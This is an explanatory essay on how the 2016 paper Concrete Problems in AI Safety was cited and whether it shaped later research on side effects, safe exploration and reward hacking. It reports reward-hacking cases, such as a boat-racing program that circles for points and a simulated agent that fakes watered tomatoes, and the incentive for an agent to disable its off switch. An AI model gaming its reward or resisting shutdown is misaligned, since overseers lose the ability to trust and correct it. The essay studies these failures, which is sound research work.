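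## What do the citations of Concrete Problems in AI Safety show?

Many papers cite the 2016 list, but nobody seems to have sorted those citations by purpose, as Jucker and colleagues did for the conservation questions. The available evidence is indirect. One study mapped which papers cite one another and found the list among works on the future of AI, away from the technical research the list was meant to encourage. Survey writers have borrowed its categories, and two critics have tested some of them on real failures.

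### Why there is no single total

Amodei and colleagues posted the list as a preprint on 21 June 2016 and revised it a month later. The preprint's web page links to NASA's Astrophysics Data System, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, which each keep their own running count of citations. A total therefore means little without the name of the service and the date of the count.

The counts differ mainly because the indexes cover different material. Web of Science and Scopus, which Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for their review, mostly cover peer-reviewed work, so they would miss many citations in preprints and in posts on forums such as LessWrong. Google Scholar includes preprints and theses, so its totals are usually higher. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used it for their own citation counts, collected on 27 January 2024, but do not report one for the 2016 list. For comparison, ETO reports that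 the average AI safety article has 28 citations and the average AI article has 16.

Hand-picked collections also miss papers. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* catalogues research on the safety of AI powerful enough to transform society, and ranks papers from 2016 to 2020 by citations. Its compilers aimed for full coverage of only 17 organisations with some focus on safety. A commenter, apparently Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the 2016 and 2021 lists, pointed out that they had therefore included a Dan Hendrycks paper with co-authors at DeepMind, but not another he published the same year without them. The missing paper had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 ranking by a wide margin.

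### Eight technical clusters

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, came closest to showing who cites the list, although their aim was to find clusters of papers that contained AI safety research and see how those clusters had grown. They used the Map of Science, a tool from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that groups scholarly papers that often cite one another.

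They looked for research on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns its objective from people instead of being given a fixed one. They took their keywords from a DeepMind blog post, a list of research topics from the funder Open Philanthropy, a 2018 literature review, and the papers cited in these three overviews of the field.

Toner and Acharya first kept the clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI, which left 42. They then read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each and dropped clusters on other subjects, such as spelling correction and electronic health records. For the remaining 13, they judged the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers and kept the clusters in which at least 40% seemed relevant to AI safety. Eight clusters remained, containing 15,197 papers in total.

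| Area | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine learning systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to interpret | 3,521 | 86% |
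| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring objectives from behaviour or feedback | 1,352 | 81% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% |

The estimates have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and the last two are less certain. An appendix to the same study gives 56% and 59% for those clusters, which would still put both above the 40% cutoff.

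Toner and Acharya named the most-cited papers in each area. In robustness, these were the 2014 and 2015 papers that introduced adversarial examples. The first showed that changes too small to see could make an image classifier confidently label a school bus an ostrich. The second offered an explanation for such errors and had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the study. In interpretability, a 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus on seeing what happens inside image-recognition networks had more than twice as many citations as the next paper. In reward learning, the most-cited paper was a 2009 survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, followed by two papers from 2000 and 2004 on inferring a system's objective from its behaviour.

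All six appeared before the 2016 list, so these areas already had the papers that later became their standard references. The list probably doesn't explain why publications in the robustness clusters grew rapidly from around 2017. Most of that research was on adversarial examples, which are not one of the list's five problems, and Toner and Acharya linked its growth to the 2014 and 2015 papers.

The commenter on *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* gave a similar account of verification, which means proving that a neural network will behave within certain limits. He thought academics had taken it up because two early papers, one of which he co-wrote, had shown promising ways to do it. If topics usually grow this way, a list of problems is at a disadvantage, because it suggests what to try but contains no results showing that the attempt will work.

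The commenter and one of the compilers also disagreed about which papers counted as safety research. The compiler was inclined to leave out Hendrycks's papers because they would have appeared even if nobody had been worried about transformative AI. The commenter agreed that similar papers would probably have come out within three years, but thought it unreasonable to require that a paper be irreplaceable. Getting research done up to three years sooner would still be steering, but it would be very hard to see in a citation count because the papers that would otherwise have come later were never written.

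### The list's place on the map

Toner and Acharya also found a ninth cluster that did not meet their criteria because it was not mainly technical. Its 1,268 papers covered subjects such as superintelligence, the philosophy of intelligence and public opinion about AI, along with a small amount of technical safety research. They judged about 41% of the papers, or roughly 520, relevant to AI safety.

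The 2016 list was the second most cited work in this cluster, behind *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book in which Ray Kurzweil predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence within a few decades. The next two were *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom's book on the risks of AI far more intelligent than people, and *Mind Children* (1988) by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

Concrete Problems in AI Safety was meant to move away from what Olah called "very hypothetical and speculative" discussion, so it is odd to find it in this group. Toner and Acharya also noticed the contrast and described the list as a paper by AI researchers for AI researchers.

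One explanation is that many papers cite the list only in passing. For example, a philosopher writing about the long-term risks of AI might cite it only to show that machine learning researchers take safety seriously. Similarly, Toner and Acharya thought that many papers probably cited *Mind Children* only for Moravec's paradox, the idea that tasks people find easy, such as walking, are hard for computers, and vice versa.

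But the map doesn't show that most citations of the list are of this kind. CSET's method puts each paper in a single cluster, however many other clusters cite it. Suppose that 1,000 papers cite the list, with 250 in the cluster on AI's future and 50 in each of 15 technical clusters. The method would probably put the list in the cluster on AI's future, which has five times as many of the citing papers as any other cluster, even though three-quarters of the citing papers are technical.

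The list is especially likely to be affected by this because its five problems belong to different research communities. The 2009 survey of robot learning is also a review, but it covers one family of methods, so the papers that cite it probably also cite one another. That may be why the survey became the most-cited work in its area while the list ended up in a different area from its own.

We can infer very little from the list's absence from the technical rankings. Toner and Acharya ranked papers within the eight clusters, and the list was in a ninth, so it could not have appeared however often technical researchers cited it. With CSET's data, one could count the papers in every cluster that cite the list, but Toner and Acharya did not report such a count. A count made now would have to use new clusters, because the ones in the study have not existed in their old form since CSET redrew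 the map in August 2021.

The eight clusters also miss much of the research on the list's own problems. Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their keywords because researchers use the phrase in many areas of machine learning. They did not search for "side effects" or "reward hacking" either, though they did search for "specification gaming", which means much the same as "reward hacking". They searched for "scalable supervision" but not "scalable oversight", though both terms appear in the list.

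"Safe exploration" was a keyword, but none of the eight clusters is mainly about it. Toner and Acharya warned that some research on reward learning might be in general clusters on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), and some research on safe exploration could be there too. Even a complete record of citations from these eight clusters would leave out many of the researchers the list was most likely to influence.

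### Citing the list as a classification

Some authors cite the list to divide up the subject. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, summarises the five problems in its safety chapter and moves the cleaning robot into a household. It then compares the list with the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, describing the 2016 list as more focused on alignment and robustness, and the 2021 list as broader because it adds monitoring and systemic effects.

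The chapter instead divides its analysis into cases where an assistant lacks the ability to do its task and cases where a capable assistant pursues the wrong goal. It does return to one of the list's problems, safe exploration. It warns that widely used assistants will face this problem because they will meet new situations and may have to try things to learn what works. For example, a medical assistant might respond to a new disease by suggesting a trial that leaves the participants with lasting ill health.

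The chapter also explains that the problem is hard to solve for a chatbot because no fallback is safe in every situation. Ending a conversation is often the cautious choice, but it could be dangerous if the user is in psychological distress.

This citation is hard to classify as passing or substantive. The chapter's argument would lose little without the summary of the list. However, the passage on safe exploration takes its problem from the list and applies it to a kind of system that barely existed in 2016. It discusses the risk without reporting an experiment or proposing a method for reducing it.

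In *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues (2024) reviewed research up to January 2023 on the problems set by AI2050, a $125 million programme that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund. The second problem concerns safety and robustness. They name systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as the main approaches to it, the same four headings that Hendrycks and colleagues used in 2021.

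The match is probably not a coincidence, but the contents differ. Hendrycks and colleagues included using machine learning to detect network intruders in systemic safety. Under the same heading, Leech and colleagues discuss running AI systems on trustworthy software and in secure environments, and the social setting that determines how a system performs. So even a survey that repeats a list's headings may not cover the research proposed in the list.

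If other survey writers also prefer the newer headings, citations of the 2016 list could fall without any drop in research on its problems. Surveys could also keep adding to its citation count long after researchers had moved on to other problems.

A single paper can also cite the list for several reasons. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started their search for papers from it, and also cited it as an example of work that separates concrete problems from long-term dangers and as a review of an established area. They used a scheme from DeepMind for their own classification of risks. The share of citations for each purpose could therefore depend on whether one counts papers or individual mentions.

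### Does the classification fit real failures?

Two of the list's critics, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, made the most use of its definitions. In a short workshop paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, they took three of the five problems, found real cases that seemed to fit each one, and asked what had gone wrong. The public version dates from 2024, though its newest references are from 2020. They could not have written the paper without the list, so its citation is substantive. They concluded that the list's vocabulary leaves out many of the organisational and social causes of failure.

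For safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two fatal crashes. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida after failing to tell the lorry's white side from the sky. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona after failing to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. They argued that both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, where such failures were to be expected.

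Raji and Dobbe were more interested in why the safeguards had not worked. Both cars had a human backup, which failed because of how people used it. Uber's test driver was looking at her phone, and the company's managers could check drivers' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe quote the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated both crashes, as blaming an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken control but was not ready to, having relied too heavily on the automation.

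Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. A lawsuit accused Netflix of exposing customers' private records through the contest. They used it to argue that the people who control a system can knowingly accept harm to others, which an account of *unintended* effects will miss. They also pointed to harms from building AI systems, such as poorly paid data labelling and the use of people's photographs to train facial recognition.

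For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe chose the example of a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a hospital in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from medical guidelines and published studies. Regulators then approved a new drug on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors changed their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient. Raji and Dobbe suggested that machine learning may be unsuitable for some tasks.

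The best reply is that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" never claimed to cover all of this. Its abstract presents accidents as "one such potential impact" of AI, and the paper excludes privacy. Much of the Netflix case is therefore outside its scope, both because it concerns privacy and because the harm came from a company's decision to release data, not from anything an AI system did. The Watson case fits the list quite well, because the system learned from substitutes for the information that mattered, which was hard to get.

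The crashes fit less well, but only partly for the reason Raji and Dobbe gave. Neither car was clearly trying out an action to learn from the result. Both failed to recognise something on the road, which seems more like distributional shift. Raji and Dobbe also chose the handful of cases themselves, so the cases can't show how often organisational failures matter more than technical ones.

The Uber case is still hard to answer completely, because sorting accidents by where the design went wrong leaves no category for a company that has a safeguard and neglects it. The list can reasonably omit such failures as a guide for machine learning researchers, since they are not the people who would fix them. But some people who cite the list use it to classify AI accidents, and for that purpose the gap is serious. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* avoids the worst of this problem by putting a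 section on safety engineering before its summary of the list. That section includes normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems complex enough for several things to fail at once.

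## Did Concrete Problems start research on side effects and safe exploration?

The 2016 list probably made research on side effects happen sooner. It had much less effect on research on safe exploration, which was already established. Both problems appeared in the same paper and got the same publicity, so they make a useful comparison.

### What came before June 2016

Researchers had a standard way to state the safe exploration problem long before Concrete Problems. In a constrained Markov decision process, a program maximizes its reward while keeping a separate quantity, such as the expected number of collisions, below a limit. Eitan Altman published a book on these processes in 1999. In 2012 Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed a different rule, under which a program explores only where it can very probably get back to a safe state. Martin Pecka and Tomas Svoboda published an overview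 of safe exploration in 2014, and Javier García and Fernando Fernández published a 44-page survey of safe reinforcement learning in 2015. The name "safe exploration" also predates the list, since it appears in the titles of the 2012 and 2014 papers.

Much less earlier research had addressed side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) traced the problem to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem is that an action can change too many things for anyone to list in practice. Krakovna and colleagues also wrote that machine learning researchers had mostly studied side effects as part of safe exploration.

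Side effects and safe exploration are different problems. Researchers who study safe exploration usually assume that someone has already specified what counts as dangerous, and they try to prevent it while the program learns. A robot could finish training without an accident and later break vases as a side effect of its work, because its objective doesn't cover vases.

### A box in a corner

DeepMind researchers published a test for side effects in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), 17 months after *Concrete Problems*. The paper introduced small worlds for eight safety problems, each on a grid of at most ten squares by ten. In the one for side effects, a program has to reach a goal with a box in the way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, where the program could push it back later.

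The program earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for every step, so the short route scores higher. The researchers also keep a second score, which the program does not receive. This score deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two scores differed. Leike and colleagues noted that this was unsurprising, because neither program had a way to handle such problems. The result mainly gave later researchers a baseline to improve on.

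The box world is only part of the experiment that Amodei and colleagues proposed, because the box is always in the same place.

### Penalising lost options

Concrete Problems had suggested penalising a program for changing its environment, and had pointed out problems with the obvious ways to do it. If the penalty compares the world with how it was at the start, the program will also try to prevent changes it didn't cause, including those people make. If the penalty compares the world with what would have happened had the program done nothing, someone has to define "nothing". It can't simply mean stopping, because stopping suddenly can be unsafe, for example when a robot is carrying a heavy box.

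Krakovna and colleagues split the problem into two choices: which state of the world to compare with, and how to measure the difference. For the second, they proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possible states of the world have become harder to reach:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(b, s) - R(c, s),\ 0\big)$$

Here *S* is the set of possible states, *c* is the current state and *b* is the baseline, the state used for comparison. *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the program can get from state *x* to state *s*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the program can get there and 0 if it can't. The program maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β is a number the designer chooses.

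Suppose a robot can stand in ten places and a vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20, since it could break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only the ten states with a broken vase. It has lost ten of the 20 states, so the penalty is 0.5. If the robot walks around the vase, it can still reach all 20 states and the penalty is zero.

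If the shortcut through the vase saves two steps, and each step costs one point, the robot scores higher by walking round it whenever β is above 4. Krakovna and colleagues also wanted a robot to be able to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If breaking the eggs carries the same penalty of 0.5 and the omelette is worth 50 points, the robot will still make it if β is below 100. The penalty therefore discourages damage that is easy to avoid without forbidding damage the task requires.

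The penalty also depends on how much the robot breaks. With two vases, breaking one gives a penalty of 0.5, and breaking both gives 0.75 in total. Earlier methods checked only whether the robot could get back to the baseline, so they gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase or a hundred. In the box world, that older measure failed with every baseline Krakovna and colleagues tried, because the program could not exactly undo either way of moving the box. Relative reachability led to nearly the best possible score.

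The choice of baseline also mattered. In one test, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, a program using relative reachability took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would be irreversible. It scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best, while a program with no penalty scored 0.8. This is the interference that Amodei and colleagues had warned about in 2016.

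In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the program earns a reward for saving it. The vase would have broken if the program had never done anything, so a penalty that uses inaction as its baseline can apply at every step while the vase stays whole. Under some versions of the penalty, the program rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break. Leike and colleagues had foreseen this kind of behaviour a year earlier.

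The solution was to compare each action with doing nothing for that one step. The program is then penalized only once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Krakovna and colleagues adapted this baseline from a competing method. They did not claim to have solved the whole problem. For example, a car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, which would spill any coffee inside anyway, so the penalty would ignore an action that spilled it. The exact calculation also compares every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid.

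### Keeping other goals possible

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the competing method, attainable utility preservation. It measures how well the program could pursue a set of other goals if it switched to them, rather than counting states. It penalises any action that changes that ability, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase makes every goal that involves a whole vase harder to achieve, so it incurs a penalty even if the designer never mentioned vases.

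The other goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30, and found that as few as five were enough. They reasoned that an action that ruins many unrelated goals will probably also ruin the one the designer had in mind.

Unlike relative reachability in its usual form, the method penalises gains as well as losses. This matters when someone is about to switch the program off, because disabling the off switch would make the program more likely to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not count that gain.

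Turner and colleagues tested several programs in five small worlds, including the DeepMind box world. Their full method got the best outcome in all five, relative reachability in three, and an ordinary learning program in two. But they thought relative reachability would also pass all five if it used their baseline and penalised gains. The full method had a perfect model of each world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test.

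### From a grid to SafeLife

These worlds were too small to show whether the methods would work elsewhere. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0*, at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. It uses Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. A program earns points by building patterns in marked places or by removing red cells. The grid also contains green patterns, which earn no points and break easily, and a single move can start a chain of changes far away.

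The side-effect score measures roughly how far the green cells would have to move to restore the pattern that would have existed without the program. Wainwright and Eckersley warned researchers not to train directly on this score, because a program that learned to protect green cells would not have learned to avoid side effects in general. Their own programs earned plenty of reward but did a lot of damage. A simple penalty for changing the environment made them safe only in limited situations.

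SafeLife generates new levels automatically, so it is much closer than the box world to the changing obstacle course proposed in the list. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used SafeLife to test attainable utility preservation with a single auxiliary goal, generated by a neural network trained on data from the program's random moves. They compared this method with PPO, a standard training method with no penalty for side effects.

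| SafeLife task | Reward compared with PPO | Side effects compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The method reduced side effects in every task, and in two of the four it also earned more reward, although Wainwright and Eckersley had expected safety to reduce performance. A crude penalty for any change from the starting state caused fewer side effects than the method did in the second and third tasks, but it earned less reward. The main tests used the same levels the programs had trained on. In a separate experiment with new levels in every episode, the method still caused fewer side effects than PPO, though side effects generally increased with the number of levels. When Turner and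 colleagues set the penalty too high, the program stopped moving.

### Did these researchers take the problem from the list?

Three of the first four papers cite the list for something important. Leike and colleagues cite only the list when they introduce the problem of side effects, and they discuss several of its proposed solutions. Krakovna and colleagues cite it in their first sentence, alongside a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues use a passage from the list to explain why objectives go wrong. They also reject its proposal to limit a program's control over its future surroundings.

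Amodei and colleagues had doubts about that proposal themselves. Empowerment, the standard measure of control, is the number of different outcomes a program can reliably choose between. A button that cuts the power to a million homes offers only two outcomes, so it would add little to the measure. Penalising empowerment could also encourage a robot to destroy a vase now so that it would not have the option later.

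These citations are substantive, and none of the list's six authors co-wrote the papers. But in SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley cite the list only as one of several surveys of safety problems, even though their test is the closest to the one the list proposed. They took their approach to measuring side effects from Krakovna and colleagues, so the list may have influenced them indirectly.

The case that Concrete Problems steered research is still weaker than these citations suggest. The list was one of several attempts between 2014 and 2016 to turn worries about AI into technical problems. Stuart Armstrong had been discussing side effects since 2012, and in 2016 he wrote a paper on interrupting AI systems with Laurent Orseau, who co-wrote both DeepMind papers. DeepMind's researchers could have got the idea directly from Armstrong. In 2017, Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein published a more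 formal proposal under the name "low impact".

However, Armstrong's informal discussion had been available for four years before the list without leading to a similar series of experiments. After the list, researchers in several places tested its suggestions, found faults in them and built on one another's corrections. There was little existing research to record, so the list did much more than that. It probably sped up the later work and may have started some of it. It also seems to have helped establish "side effects" as the name for the problem, since far more of the later titles use that phrase than "low impact".

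The researchers involved were a fairly small circle. Krakovna and colleagues thanked Turner and Armstrong for their help, and Turner and colleagues thanked Krakovna. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), which also cites the list, thanks Turner, Armstrong and Wainwright. The list may have helped these people agree on a problem, but this doesn't show that it persuaded machine learning researchers in general to work on it.

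### Side effects after 2020

Research on side effects was spreading by the end of 2020. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) used SafeLife's signal for side effects to train a separate safety program that could work across different tasks. Amodei and colleagues had suggested something similar, reasoning that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs but should both avoid knocking over furniture. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) cites the 2016 list and at least six papers with "side effects" in their titles.

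It is less clear what happened to research on side effects next. Some of it moved under the heading of power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 thesis, includes a chapter on attainable utility preservation. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed safety papers up to 2023 and sorted the risks into eight types, none of which was side effects. This could be because research on the topic declined, because it was always small, or because its papers were placed under a broader heading such as misspecified systems.

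Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of papers on side effects. One could make a rough estimate by counting the papers that cite relative reachability or attainable utility preservation each year and checking how many use either method. Until someone does, a decline after 2021 is plausible but unproven.

The older methods would be hard to apply unchanged to language-model agents, which can write code or carry out other tasks over many steps. In its original form, attainable utility preservation has to estimate how well an agent could pursue each auxiliary goal after every possible action. It also has no principled way to set the size of the penalty.

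At least one recent project has adapted the method. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the penalty but replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be weaker models. It cites both the 2016 list and Turner's work. This line of research had therefore not ended by 2026, but one paper can't show whether most researchers who study agents that exceed their assigned task know about it or use it.

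### Safe exploration and its benchmarks

Concrete Problems' main contribution to safe exploration was to suggest what an established field should do next. Amodei and colleagues noted that some existing methods had not been tried with deep neural networks. They also asked for a suite of test environments with many different kinds of danger, so that a program could not succeed by learning to avoid just one.

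DeepMind's gridworlds included a small test of this kind, in which a robot has to cross an island without touching the water, even while it is still learning. The robot always knows its distance from the water. Leike and colleagues credited the problem to the surveys of 2014 and 2015 rather than to the list, which they cited for side effects in the same paper. They also remarked that they had not yet seen much work combining safe exploration with deep reinforcement learning, a gap already noted in the list 17 months earlier.

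Amodei, the list's first author, did some of the follow-up work himself. In January 2017, his *Opportunities for Practical Safety Research in OpenAI Universe* presented all five problems as research opportunities on a platform that OpenAI had built for training AI agents. He later worked with Alex Ray and Joshua Achiam on *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. It scores a program separately on reward and on how often it breaks safety constraints, much as in a constrained Markov decision process. Safety-Gymnasium extended Safety Gym in 2023.

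Safety Gym is the kind of benchmark that Concrete Problems proposed, but Amodei co-wrote both papers. His Safety Gym co-author Achiam had also published a method for training programs under safety constraints in 2017. The benchmark therefore shows that one of the list's authors pursued his own agenda, and it provides little evidence about whether the list persuaded anyone else.

Other researchers noticed the benchmark. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh chose the 2019 paper as one of two representative works on unsafe exploration, based on citation counts. Safe reinforcement learning was also one of the four main clusters of terms in the papers they reviewed, and it focused on controlling programs under constraints. Researchers already used that approach before 2016, so the size of the cluster is poor evidence that the list started this research.

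Most of this research was on a problem that people were already studying under the same name when Concrete Problems listed it. The paper may have sped up the move to deep neural networks and shared benchmarks, but much of that move would probably have happened anyway as deep reinforcement learning spread.

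## Does later work on reward hacking, scalable oversight and distributional shift trace back to the list?

Scalable oversight traces most clearly to the 2016 list, though two of the list's authors did much of the early research. The list helped spread the name "reward hacking", but the main studies of it came years later, mostly in response to behaviour that researchers had seen in their own systems. Distributional shift was an established subject long before 2016, and the list seems to have had little effect on it.

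### Reward hacking before 2016, and the boat race

Researchers had long known that a program can meet a formal goal in a way nobody wanted. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an evolutionary program that was supposed to design a timekeeping circuit. It produced a radio instead, which picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer. Economists had Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people use it as a target. AI theorists studied wireheading, in which a program tampers with the source of its own reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proposed the "delusion box", a device that lets a program distort what it perceives so that it seems to be earning a high reward.

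Amodei and colleagues treated all of these as cases of one problem. They described six causes and ten possible defences. One cause was that a reward learned by a neural network may be badly wrong for some inputs. One defence was the trip wire, a loophole that designers deliberately leave open and monitor so that they can tell if the system exploits it. They noted that most earlier research had been theoretical and asked for experiments that would produce reward hacking and test remedies. They suggested starting with more realistic delusion boxes.

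DeepMind's 2017 gridworlds, which included the box in a corner, came close to this request. In one, a program has to water tomatoes but can also stand on a square that acts as a small delusion box, making every tomato look watered. But Orseau, who had helped invent the delusion box, co-wrote the gridworlds paper, so DeepMind hardly needed the list to think of it. Another co-author, Tom Everitt, had posted a paper on wireheading in May 2016, a month before the list appeared.

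The best-known example came from Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the list, and Jack Clark, his colleague at OpenAI. In December 2016 they described a boat-racing program that the 2021 list later used as an example. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the program learned to go round in circles collecting points without finishing the race. Clark and Amodei already had the term "reward hacking" when they noticed this behaviour in a game that was not built to show it.

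Papers still cite the boat today, but few researchers made reward hacking their main subject in the first several years after the list appeared. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) described reward hacking as "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied". Another paper from that year calls it the first peer-reviewed work to focus on the problem, to its authors' knowledge. If that is right, more than five years passed between the list's request for experiments and the first peer-reviewed study focused on reward hacking. Research on side effects moved faster, though it had less to build on.

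Pan and colleagues took four simulated tasks and wrote nine flawed objectives for them. In one task, a program controlled some of the cars on a motorway with a slip road. Its designers wanted short journeys, but the objective rewarded high average speed. Small neural networks learned to merge into the traffic. Larger ones kept their cars stopped on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down, but it also raised the average journey time, because the cars on the slip road never finished their journeys.

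The true objective suffered in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size. In most cases the flawed and true objectives were positively correlated, so checking the correlation would have reassured a designer. Amodei and colleagues had warned of this, but the paper doesn't cite them. It cites the 2021 list instead, when it describes addressing reward hacking as a goal of safety research. Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both lists and this study, so at least one of the study's authors must have known the earlier list despite the missing citation.

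### A definition and a curve

The paper that credited Pan and colleagues with being first also gave what it called the first formal definition. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) compared two rewards, the proxy that a program maximises and the true reward that its designer cares about. They called the pair hackable if there are two policies, or ways of behaving, π and π′, for which

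$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

where *J* is the total reward a policy earns on average. Switching from π to π′ then improves the proxy and makes the true result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that switches from cleaning the other two rooms to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy score from 0 to 1, while the owner's score falls from 2 to 1. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, the owner's score can't fall when the proxy score rises, because any rise means at least one more clean room, and the most the owner can lose in exchange is the kitchen.

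That second case is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, which earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 for the owner. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy rises to 1 and the owner's score falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a program can randomize its actions with any probabilities, some change in policy can always raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them is the same whatever the program does.

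This result is less worrying than it sounds, because the definition counts a pair as hackable even if no training method would ever find the bad policy. Skalse and colleagues said the definition was arguably too strict. But the result does rule out the hope that a designer could make a proxy completely safe by leaving a few details out of the true objective.

A month later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured how much damage a flawed reward does in practice, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Language-model companies had begun to use reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score well with the reward model. Too much of this training makes the answers worse. The researchers wanted to know when this happens, but paying people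 for enough comparisons would have been too expensive.

So they replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold standard.

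The simplest way to optimise is to have the language model write *n* answers and keep the one the proxy likes best. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would originally have written. The coefficients α and β depend on the reward model. At first the α term dominates and the answers improve. As *d* grows, the β term catches up. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β.

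For instance, with α = 1 and β = 0.2 (invented values), the gold score peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. With more answers to choose from, the proxy score keeps rising but the gold score falls. The formula for reinforcement learning replaces β*d* with β log *d*, and the gold score again rises and then falls.

Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the answers got worse more slowly. The proxy's errors did no more harm with a larger language model than with a smaller one, whereas in the traffic simulation the larger networks behaved worse. But Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, and their gold standard was itself a model that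 could differ from people in ways the experiment couldn't detect.

Neither this paper nor the one by Skalse and colleagues cites the 2016 list. John Schulman co-wrote both the list and the OpenAI study, and David Krueger, who co-wrote the formal definition, had given detailed comments on a draft of the list. So all three of the 2022 papers had an author who knew the list well, though a search for citations would connect none of them to it. However, people close enough to the list to write it or comment on a draft were probably already interested in the problem.

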